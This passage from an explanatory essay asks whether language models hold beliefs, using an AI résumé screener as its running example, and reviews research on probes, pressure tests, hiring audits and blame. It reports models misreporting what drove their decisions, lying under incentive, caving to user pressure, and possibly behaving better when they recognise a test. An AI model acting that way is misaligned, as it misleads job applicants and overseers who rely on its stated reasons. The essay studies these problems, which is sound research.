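Weaker models' decisions also depended on the wording. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision under a stated threshold. The effect almost disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models may have degrees of belief that don't match the probabilities they state. They don't treat the effect as proof that these models lack beliefs, since a person who dislikes risk might also hesitate over the bet.

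For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. A vendor with a strong model might therefore learn a lot by asking it "How likely is it that A would outperform B?", but would still have to check that the answer fits the recommendation.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to a conversation. They had two models write out their reasoning on the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two screening sessions with identical résumés could settle on different credences, each fairly steady within its session. This partly supports Goldstein and Lederman's view that each conversation has its own agent. But answers given after one piece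 of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another, so conversations with the same model also have something in common.

An interpretationist can take these results as fairly direct evidence of belief in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything. They also tested only one-off decisions about a single yes-or-no fact.

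### When nobody can check who is stronger

A medical test can show whether a patient has kidney disease, but there is no such test for "A is the stronger candidate." The main prediction test would still work on hiring claims, because it compares a model's answers with each other and not with the truth. The betting prompts wouldn't work until someone specified how to decide which candidate is "stronger," since until then nobody could pay out the bet.

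The vendor could instead use a claim that might turn out true or false, such as "A would get a higher performance rating than B after one year." The vendor would then learn the screener's credence in that claim, which may differ from the screener's view of who is stronger. A manager might also rate people partly on how much they resemble the manager. If the employer hires only one of the candidates, the other will have no rating to compare.

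A failed test becomes harder to interpret if the vendor keeps the word "stronger". The screener might choose A when asked for the better engineer and B when asked whom to interview first, because B can start on Monday. These answers don't fit a single number, but they don't contradict each other, and a recruiter could sensibly give both.

*Incoherent Values?* describes a check that doesn't depend on there being a true answer. Researchers make a slightly better version of an option. If a model prefers A to B, and the improved A to the original A, it should also prefer the improved A to B, or its preferences form a cycle. The researchers conclude that language models still have some way to go before they are fully coherent agents. If a screener preferred candidate A to candidate B, the vendor could run this check by adding a relevant certificate to A's résumé. If the screener then preferred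 B, it would be hard to maintain that it had a settled view of the two. Passing would show only that the view was settled, not that it was right, since a screener that always favoured polished prose could also pass.

### Which attribute drove the choice?

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) used decisions with no single correct answer. A model had to pick one of two drugs, policies or pieces of software, and none of the decisions was about hiring. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and was better than the other on at least one, so the model always had to make a trade-off. It then had to name the attribute that mattered most.

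The researchers tested four small or medium-sized models, each in two settings, one of which allowed more reasoning. For each theme, they used 400 problems to work out how a model weighed the attributes and kept back 100 to test the result. They presented every problem in four versions, varying the order of the attributes and which option came first, and collected three answers to each version.

Their formula is a *logistic regression*, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

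log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Low counts as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. Each d is A's level minus B's, so it runs from −2 to 2. β₁ to β₄ are the attributes' weights, estimated from the model's past choices, and β₀ allows for any general leaning towards the option labelled A.

Suppose the vendor has fitted this formula to many of the screener's choices between pairs of candidates, and β₀ came out as 0. With invented numbers, the choice between A and B might look like this:

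| Attribute | A | B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | High | Medium | +1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Experience | High | Low | +2 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Education | Medium | High | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| References | Low | High | −2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 1.7, so the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^−1.7), or about 0.85. Experience is the driver because it made the largest contribution on A's side, 1.2. But the screener wrote "mainly for her skills", which contributed only 0.9.

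Skills have the largest weight, so "This screener cares most about skills" would be a fair description of its choices in general. But the sentence was about A, whose lead over B in experience was twice as large as her lead in skills. A recruiter who relied on the sentence and had ten minutes to check the recommendation would look at A's code, when it would be better to check the dates of her previous jobs.

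If A and B had equal experience, the total would fall to 0.5 and the probability of choosing A to about 0.62. If they had equal skills instead, the probability would be about 0.69. A would still be the more likely choice in both cases, but losing her advantage in experience would reduce her chances more.

In Freedman and Toni's experiments, the formula correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices they had kept back. Giving every attribute the same weight predicted 69.2%, and counting which option was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. So the models weighed some attributes more heavily than others, and did so fairly consistently. But the attribute a model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time, ranging from 55.9% for software to 69.7% for policy. Asking the same model in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was gave almost the same figure, 61.3%.

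Some of these mismatches are small mistakes, such as naming the runner-up when two attributes contribute almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the models named something other than the driver 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% where the top two were furthest apart. The driver is also an estimate. Freedman and Toni tried two alternative formulas that predicted choices about equally well, and any two of the three formulas gave different drivers in roughly 4% to 7% of cases.

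The researchers tested whether the formula or the model's own report was the better guide by removing one attribute at a time in 314 cases where the two disagreed. Removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named, so the formula was the better guide. But the models did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced one of a drug's attributes with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of its packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

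Freedman and Toni call the pattern "superficial belief", after Schwitzgebel's superficialism, and they claim it only in a weak form. Even the weak claim may be too strong, because the chosen option was the same across two versions of a problem only 73.3% of the time. A set of weights also looks more like a preference than a belief, since the formula would fit equally well whether the screener believed A was the better engineer or simply tended to pick people with long careers.

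### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that behaviour alone would show whether a language model has beliefs. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't collect the money and might not be motivated by it. Smolin and Wilder later found that strong models responded consistently to bets for only imaginary points, which weakens this worry. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed looking instead inside the model for a state that marks a claim as true or false and that the model uses to produce its text.

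One of their examples is an imagined model that interviews job candidates, recommends some and justifies its choices. The model might rely on race or gender while giving other reasons, and nobody could rule this out by reading those reasons. They propose four criteria for belief, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is *accuracy*, which means the state should be right about things the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. Testing this requires settled facts, such as which country Paris is in. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude disputed claims, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, and "A is the stronger candidate" would have to be excluded too. Researchers would need to validate a probe on other facts and then trust it on the claim about A. But the probe might be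 detecting something that coincides with truth on settled facts, such as whether most people would agree with a claim. What most recruiters would say about A and B could differ from the truth.

*Coherence* means that the state should obey the rules of logic and stay the same when a statement is reworded. If a probe finds "A is stronger than B" marked as true, it should find the same for "B is weaker than A" and the opposite for "A is not stronger than B". This check is useful in hiring because nobody has to know which candidate is actually stronger to run it. But it is weak evidence on its own, because a state that represents "most recruiters would choose A" instead of "A is stronger" could also pass.

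*Uniformity* requires one method of reading the state to work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the traits that predict job performance. The vendor would depend heavily on this criterion to justify training a probe on cities and then using it on engineers. It is also the most practical of the four. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers would then struggle to find out what it believed about a new one.

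Finally, *use* requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers edit the state for "umbrellas keep people dry" so that it reads as false, the advice should change. Belief is harder to test this way than grammar, where changing a noun from plural to singular should change the verb, because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. A system whose goal was to mislead the recruiter would need accurate beliefs about A as much as an honest one would.

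Early probes did badly by these standards. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two of them. Azaria and Mitchell had trained the first on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of them negative. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would score 50%. This happened even when the probe had some training on other negative sentences. Burns and colleagues had trained the second to look for coherence, and it also failed on negations. Such a probe would be no use to B, because it might give much the same reading for "A is the stronger candidate" and "A is not the stronger candidate".

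These results show that the probes were bad instruments, but not that the models lacked beliefs. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests one reason for the failures. Models seem to represent truth along two directions in their activations, one that applies generally and one that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could easily fail to separate the two.

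Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria and got more favourable results. In large models, their probes were good at separating true statements from false ones, and they could reliably change the models' behaviour by shifting activations along the directions the probes had found. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were especially good for single attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts.

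That is the best internal evidence so far, but it concerns models in general, and moderate coherence may not be enough for a comparison as close as the one between A and B.

In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet all four criteria without being a belief. It could be an acceptance, like that of the recruiter who applies the 40% rule for experience without agreeing with it. An acceptance also guides behaviour, has to be reasonably coherent and can turn up in many subjects. They say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas acceptances shift with what is at stake. They think current probes are too crude to detect this difference.

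To look for belief in the screener, the vendor could first tell it that a wasted interview would have no consequences, and then that one would lose the employer an important client. Higher stakes could reasonably change whether the screener recommends an interview, but they shouldn't change its view of which candidate is stronger. Then the vendor could add evidence, such as a failed coding test, which should change that view.

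Friedman and Duede take an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, and researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that such signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced much more localised ones. They then applied localised signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers may not know what to look for inside a screener until they know how its recommendations change across employers, instructions and evidence. Probes can still be useful. If rewording changed the screener's stated reasons but not its choices, a probe might help to explain why.

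### Pressure without evidence

People keep some beliefs even when they lose an argument about them. Someone who can't answer a clever sceptic still believes that 2 + 2 = 4. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models keep such beliefs, using eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

The test used five propositions, including that the Earth is round, that people landed on the Moon and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. In each conversation, the user began by asserting the opposite and then applied 20 kinds of pressure in turn. Some appealed to friendship or trust. Others were philosophical, such as the argument that a model can't really know anything because it has only its training data to go on. The user offered no specific evidence against the proposition. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed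 the false claim or openly suspended judgment.

Every model gave way at some point. Several of the older ones accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends should trust each other. The newer models resisted such appeals better, and some kept their position even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They eventually gave way to philosophical arguments. They conceded that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training data, and then treated this general point as a reason to doubt the particular fact. They could have accepted the argument and still maintained the fact, as most people presumably would.

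Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any run, so their results show that models can give way but not how often they do. They didn't test people on the same conversations or check whether models gave up less central facts more easily. An early version of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded that all current models fall short of human-level cognition. The later version claims only that these five propositions did not behave like core beliefs under these conditions, which the evidence supports much better.

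"A is the stronger candidate" shouldn't be a core belief, because a sensible recruiter would drop it on learning that A had invented her last job. The vendor should want a screener that changes its recommendation for that reason but not because a recruiter writes "We've worked together for months, so trust me, it's B." Switching in both cases would suggest that the screener was just following the recruiter, while never switching would suggest that it was ignoring evidence. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a recruiter who has met B may know something that isn't on the résumé, which would make it reasonable to defer to the recruiter.

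*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a standard that allows for this. A model may be stubborn or deferential overall, but on average it shouldn't give way more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. If the screener is 55% confident that A is stronger than B and 95% confident that A is stronger than a third candidate, it should be easier to talk out of the first view than the second.

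To study lying, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had to define belief in *The MASK Benchmark*, because a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. They count a model as believing an answer if it gives that answer when nobody is pressing it to lie and answers related questions consistently. They ask about each claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief" and don't count anything the model says about the claim as a lie. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often than smaller ones.

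Before asking these neutral questions, Ren and colleagues put the model in a situation where honesty conflicts with its task, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide. They then check whether what it said there contradicts its neutral answers. They avoid introducing new evidence, because a model that changed its answer in response to evidence would not be lying. But they rely on the situation to create an intention to deceive and don't measure that intention separately, so calling a contradiction a lie assumes that the model had it.

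They also leave out questions where the answer is subjective or widely debated, which rules out "A is the stronger candidate". The method would better suit factual claims about the candidates. If A's résumé shows three years of Python, the vendor could ask the screener several times how much experience A has, then tell it that the recruiter has promised a manager someone with five years. If the screener answered "three" each time but then wrote "five", it would contradict its own consistent answer, which would be better evidence of dishonesty than any dispute over who is stronger.

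### Changed belief or role-play?

A model that says "The Earth is flat" after 20 rounds of pressure might have changed its belief, or it might be humouring the user. After agreeing to "walk together" with the user, GPT-4o described how the horizon and the night sky would look from a flat Earth. Sokol and colleagues note that people typically elaborate on their beliefs in this way. People also add such details when they make up a story. The researchers discouraged hypothetical answers and excluded any that a model marked as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out unmarked pretence.

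The same problem would arise if the vendor told its screener to play Robin, an experienced recruiter who always argues for the less conventional candidate. As Robin, the screener recommends B. The vendor could end the role and ask again to find out whether the screener also takes B to be stronger. Ren and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4o. After it answered, they asked a question designed to take it out of character and remove the pressure to lie. Its replies about whether it had lied agreed with the researchers' verdicts in 83.6% of cases. The researchers point out that a model may stay in character even then. A model might also treat the follow-up question as the start of another role.

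Looking inside the model may not settle the question either. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts. If a capable model is told that Anna believes a red cup is blue, it answers "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. They found two separable mechanisms, a "slot" that holds the value, such as the colour, and a "router" that selects whose view the question is about. Anna's view and the facts share the same kind of slot. The researchers located the slot using questions about belief, then swapped its contents into questions about reality. According to Steele's summary of the work, this moved the answers 87% to 95% of the way towards the swapped value in three models. The routers for the two kinds of question overlapped very little.

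If a screener works like this, a probe that reads only the slot might find "B is stronger" without showing whether that is Robin's opinion or what the model treats as true. To tell which, researchers would also have to read the router. However, Anna is a character in a text the model reads, and a role the model plays may work differently.

Wilder also points out that if different personas give conflicting answers, the model might be a platform that simulates several agents, each with its own beliefs, or it might be one agent whose beliefs stay the same across personas. On the first view, Robin can believe that B is stronger while the same model, without the role, believes that A is. On the second, at least one of the two recommendations doesn't reflect what the model believes. Either way, a vendor that sells the screener as Robin has to test it with Robin's instructions in place, because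 results without them may not apply to the recommendations the recruiter sees.

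## Audits of models that rank job candidates

An employer that buys a screening model usually can't inspect its activations, but it can change one detail of an application, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. Economists have long tested human recruiters this way. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively White names than for those with distinctively Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models.

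Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, answering yes or no to a phone interview for one profile at a time. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, gave different answers to the two names in 1,396 pairs. It said yes only to the White name in 953 of them and only to the Black name in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but its gap was only 3 points, in favour of Black names, because about four-fifths of the changes cancelled out. The changes that cancelled out suggest that many applications were borderline and that almost any edit could change the answer, while the remaining lean towards Black names suggests a disposition connected with race.

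Auditors also change things other than names:

| What the auditor changes | What stays the same | What a changed recommendation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The order of A and B | Both résumés | The screener has no settled view of who is stronger |
| The name | The rest of the résumé | A disposition about a group, if the changes lean one way |
| Who or what wrote the text | The candidate's record | A disposition towards a style of writing |
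| The employer's description or instructions | The résumé and the name | A result from one prompt may not hold for another |

### When A and B swap places

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs and asked which candidate was more suitable. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. If a model saw every pair in both orders, choosing the same person both times would count once for the first position and once for the second. An overall split of 63.5 to 36.5 would therefore mean that the model chose whoever was listed first in both orders for at least 27% of pairs.

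That result doesn't rule out that the models believed something about the candidates' merits, because Rozado's CVs were closely matched and the models had to choose. A recruiter who is convinced that A and B are equally good, but has to name one, might say "A" simply because A's résumé was on top.

Two later audits support this reading. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared versions of the same résumé with and without a section on community activities and interests. When nine open-weight models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked whichever version came first. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. In one ethnic comparison, forced choices had produced a selection rate only 39% of the comparison group's, which looked like severe discrimination, but this gap also disappeared when ties were allowed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra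 and Ravikiran, 2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank four candidates with ties allowed. The models tied every set of applications that differed only in the name or in a detail such as a hobby.

In the tests by Roy and colleagues, the order of the résumés led two of the four models to favour weaker ones. This effect is harder to explain away, because those models could answer "tie". The researchers also gave the models four résumés at a time in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was most likely to win when it came last, and less likely to win the nearer it was to the top.

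So those two models had no settled view when they compared résumés directly, but they did have some information about who was stronger. When they scored résumés one at a time, removing three required qualifications usually lowered the score, a difference that their direct comparisons often failed to reflect. A vendor that gets its scores from separate calls, such as 82 for one candidate and 76 for another, avoids the order effect. A vendor that prefers direct comparison could run both orders and report a tie whenever the answers disagree.

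Current models still show order effects, but their size and direction vary. The models Rozado tested mostly favoured the first candidate, while those Roy and colleagues tested favoured the last. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates of differing quality, coming first raised a candidate by only about a tenth of a place.

### What a name changes

Rozado also tested for gender bias by giving a model each pair of CVs twice, with the man's and woman's names swapped the second time. The models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, and more often in occupations that employ more women. When they rated each CV on its own, the difference between men and women was negligible. If the models had believed that women were better qualified, the ratings should have shown it. The result looks more like a preference that affected close choices.

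Other audits differ on which groups the models favour. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements to test mid-sized open models, most of which favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men and White applicants. Every model they tested from 2024 onwards either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, and most favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

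Vohra and Ravikiran more recently found demographic effects close to zero. None of their 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage showed an effect after they corrected for the number of tests. The gap between Black and White applicants in hiring shortlists was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and when asked afterwards about the purpose of an obvious audit, they answered that it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers also disguised some audits by varying applicants' quality as well as their names. The models described only 2% of these as fairness tests, and the rankings still showed no detectable racial effect.

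An average difference near zero can hide large effects on individuals. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes with other Indian surnames and found no significant overall difference. Yet one model scored the same weakened résumé for a surgeon 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Other large gaps favored the Scheduled Caste and Tribe surnames. These models don't seem to have had a stable view about caste, but changing the surname could still ruin an applicant's chances.

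The systems in Wilson and Caliskan's older résumé-retrieval study only measured similarity and gave no reasons. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), White-associated names ranked higher in 85% of comparisons in that study, and Black men fared worst.

A dispositionalist might say that such a system acts as if it believed White applicants were more suitable, but it has few of the other dispositions that go with that belief. It can't assert the belief, infer anything from it or drop it when somebody objects. Rozado notes that the study also found effects from résumé length and name frequency. A rare name could shift the similarity score without the system representing anything about the applicant's ability. The system is better described as having no belief, though this description doesn't change the outcome for an applicant who drops out of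 the top 10%.

### Reasons that leave out the name

A system that writes "mainly for her skills" can be wrong about itself in a way that a retrieval system can't. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real information technology résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the open models they tested showed gaps of under 2 points. When they added details a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

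Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they gave only yes-or-no answers about candidates for a job at Meta. Asking models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All the gaps favoured Black applicants and women. The gaps persisted after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description, so the models were not simply following those phrases.

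Karvonen and Marks closely examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal. In every case, the model justified both decisions in writing without mentioning race or gender. Freedman and Toni's models also often named the wrong attribute, but they at least chose from a list of relevant attributes.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such causes. One language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might matter. The software writes versions of each application with and without a factor, and the model under test judges both. The researchers report a factor as an unstated bias if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Even a remark that race is "not a factor" counts as citing it.

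In hiring, five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women, and five had one for applicants with Black-sounding names. The effects were mostly between 3 and 5 points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description didn't require it. To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased on a loan task, and the method detected 85% of these planted biases.

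In one comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. These mentions give a recruiter something to question, but they don't prove that race changed the outcome or make the model fairer.

Are these unstated beliefs? Karvonen and Marks provide some evidence of a relevant internal state. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they averaged a model's activations for each racial group and found the direction in which the averages differed. They then edited every activation v as the model read a résumé:

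v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction, v·u is how far along it the activation lies, and b is the midpoint between the groups' averages. If one group averaged 4 and the other 10, b would be 7, and the edit would move an activation at 9 back to 7. The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in the four open models where it was applied. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group.

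So these models represented something closely related to race, and it affected their decisions. In Chen and Xiao's tests, by contrast, models could often infer an applicant's ethnic background from hobbies and community work, but any effect common to the minority groups was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

An internal state can affect a model's decisions without being a belief about merit. A model might represent an applicant as Black and favour them because it believes Black applicants are better engineers, or because its training rewarded answers that avoid the appearance of discrimination. The vendor could test for the difference by submitting the same résumé under different names and asking both "How well would this person perform?" and "Should we interview this person?" If the name changed only the second answer, the model would probably have a preference about whom to interview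 rather than a belief about who is better.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results don't show that this problem has gone away, because they used short prompts without an employer's description, and similar prompts also made the models of 2025 look fair.

### A taste for its own prose

Applicants now use language models to write the résumés that other language models read. Xu, Li and Jiang (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models rewrite the summary at the top, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original. After adjusting for measurable aspects of quality, they found that the larger models favored their own versions, with a bias of 67% to 82%. GPT-4o's bias was 82%, which means that if the two versions were equally good, it would choose its own about 91% of the time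 and the person's about 9%. Some models chose their own even when human judges preferred the original.

Xu and colleagues favour the explanation that the model recognises its own work. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text did lower its bias from 82% to 61%. But GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, which self-recognition doesn't easily explain. The models were also given only the two summaries, without a work history or job description, so they had little to judge except the writing.

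Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, used newer models and gave them more information. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, and nine of the models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the scorers could also see the CV, the largest preference a model showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. By comparison, well-matched candidates outscored moderately matched ones by an average of 2.25 points when scored on their CVs alone.

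An effect this small can still keep someone from getting an interview. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used one writing model and weaker candidates used another, about two of the 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the difference in models. Roughly two more would have lost theirs even if everyone had used the same model.

Pagan and colleagues traced the preferences to features of the text. All nine scorers favored letters that resembled the job advertisement, and most of the other measured features also had some effect. After accounting for these features, they found that knowing which model had written a letter added almost nothing to the explanation. The preferences can therefore be explained without any belief about who wrote the letter. The scorers may have treated resemblance to the advertisement as a sign that the candidate was suitable, which would be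 a belief about merit based on poor evidence, or they may just have responded to the wording. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) likewise lists AI-polished prose among the changes that made screening results least stable, although the candidates' competence stayed the same.

### Does the employer need to know which?

If the employer finds that its screener gives A a higher score whenever a language model has polished her summary, it can remove the summary from what the screener reads or have several models vote. Neither fix requires a theory of belief. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, adding two small models with little self-preference cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 30%.

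The employer needs to know whether the error is random or systematic. Averaging ten runs will steady B's score if it jumps between 60 and 80 at random, but if the screener consistently takes 5 points off for B's name, averaging will only measure that deduction more precisely. The audit can distinguish the two by the direction of the changes, without establishing whether a belief causes either.

It also helps to know what triggers a model's bias. Deleting names would fix a bias triggered only by names, but not one that a college or a hobby can also trigger. Fixing the second kind may require editing the model's activations, and an employer that rents the screening model would have to ask the vendor to do that.

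Belief matters most when the employer is choosing which repair to try first. If the screener favours polished summaries because it believes they predict good work, evidence might remove the preference. The vendor could put the employer's own records in the prompt to show that polish doesn't predict good work. If the preference disappears, the screener was treating polish as evidence. If it remains, it is probably a habit that information won't correct, and the vendor should stop showing the screener the summaries. In both cases, the vendor would have to repeat the audit with the employer's actual prompt to find out whether the repair had worked.

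None of this shows whether the score of 76 was fair to B. An audit of thousands of invented applicants can show no overall bias even if one surname lowers one surgeon's score by 40 points. To answer B, the employer would have to run B's own résumé again under other names. If the screener compared it directly with A's, the employer would also have to run the two résumés in both orders.

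## Experiments on wording, perceived minds and blame

An employer can learn from an audit whether B's surname lowered the score, but not whom people will blame for it. According to the scapegoat argument, a company that says "our system believed A was better" leads people to blame the system and overlook the company. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this warning but adds that controlled and long-term studies are still needed to show how much describing AI in human terms matters. In most experiments so far, people read a short story in which an AI system does harm, then say who was responsible.

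### An agent or a tool

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500. Its publicity credited an algorithm, although a Paris art collective had picked the image, printed it and put it up for sale. The collective had apparently reused code by a 19-year-old programmer, but it kept all the money. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based an experiment with about 320 people on the case. Some read about an artist who used AI as a tool, and others about an AI artist that acted independently. In each story, the artwork either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law.

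The agent version raised the responsibility that participants gave to the AI (t = 2.59) and to the technologist who had created its learning algorithm (t = 3.16), and lowered the responsibility they gave to the human artist (t = −3.38). The t value is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction rarely arise by chance. For the AI, the paper reports a p-value of 0.0004, which would mean that chance alone produces so large a difference 4 times in 10,000. But a t of 2.59 gives a p-value of about 0.005 on the one-sided test that the paper's other figures imply, which is still significant but weaker evidence than the reported value suggests. When participants divided $400,000 in winnings or fines among the people involved, those who read the agent version gave a larger share to the technologist and a smaller one to the artist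 in both cases.

In the hiring case, the employer is like the artist, because it uses the system, and the vendor is like the technologist. If the result carries over, calling the screener an agent would shift some blame from the employer to the vendor and the screener. B could still complain about a company, though perhaps the wrong one. However, Epstein and colleagues changed both what the AI did and the words they used to describe it, and they say they can't separate the two effects. An employer that lets a screener choose its own criteria has acted differently from one that wrote the criteria, regardless of how it later describes the screener.

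*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) came closer to changing only the wording. It built on an earlier experiment in which people read about a tablecloth that caught fire. Those who read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and held her liable for more of the cost, than those who read that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin.

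In Petersen and Almor's story, a chatbot called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. tried to give advice based on "what it knew" about its users, and "made an error". In the instrument version, it was a product designed to give advice based on the company's data, and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The participants, 122 students at the University of South Carolina, rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100.

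Average blame for the AI was almost the same in the agent version (49.9) and the instrument version (49.1). But students who reported little experience with AI blamed it more in the agent version, while those who reported more experience did not (p = 0.032 for the difference between them). Petersen and Almor suggest that people who don't know how AI works accept whatever description of it they read. Most of the students reported little experience, and half rated theirs at 10 or below out of 100.

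The researchers also report that the agent version reduced the company's responsibility. This finding comes from their regression, but the company's raw average was slightly higher in the agent version (72.1) than in the instrument version (69.3). Both results can be correct, because when a regression lets the effect of wording vary with experience, its main figure for wording may describe people at one level of experience rather than the average reader. Still, an effect that doesn't appear in the averages is weak evidence that mental verbs lead people to hold companies less responsible. In both versions, the students held the company more responsible than the AI.

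Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found no substantial effect of wording in a larger sample of 815 US residents. The participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered similar questions. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two other groups read articles about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, with the same kind of difference in wording.

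The survey had 13 measures, including whether AI will replace doctors and whether humans might lose control of it. For the three measures on responsibility, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, in this case that the wording has an effect and that it has none. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three on responsibility, and were inconclusive on the other.

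This is good evidence that a few pages about what AI "thinks" do little to change people's general views, but weaker evidence about a rejection letter. Hou and colleagues varied the wording of background reading, then asked about separate incidents described the same way to everyone. Petersen and Almor varied the wording of the incident itself, as an employer would by telling B that "our screener believed another candidate was stronger". The responsibility rankings may also be hard to change. Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, which made them much more negative about its effect on society but seems to have left their rankings of users and developers unchanged.

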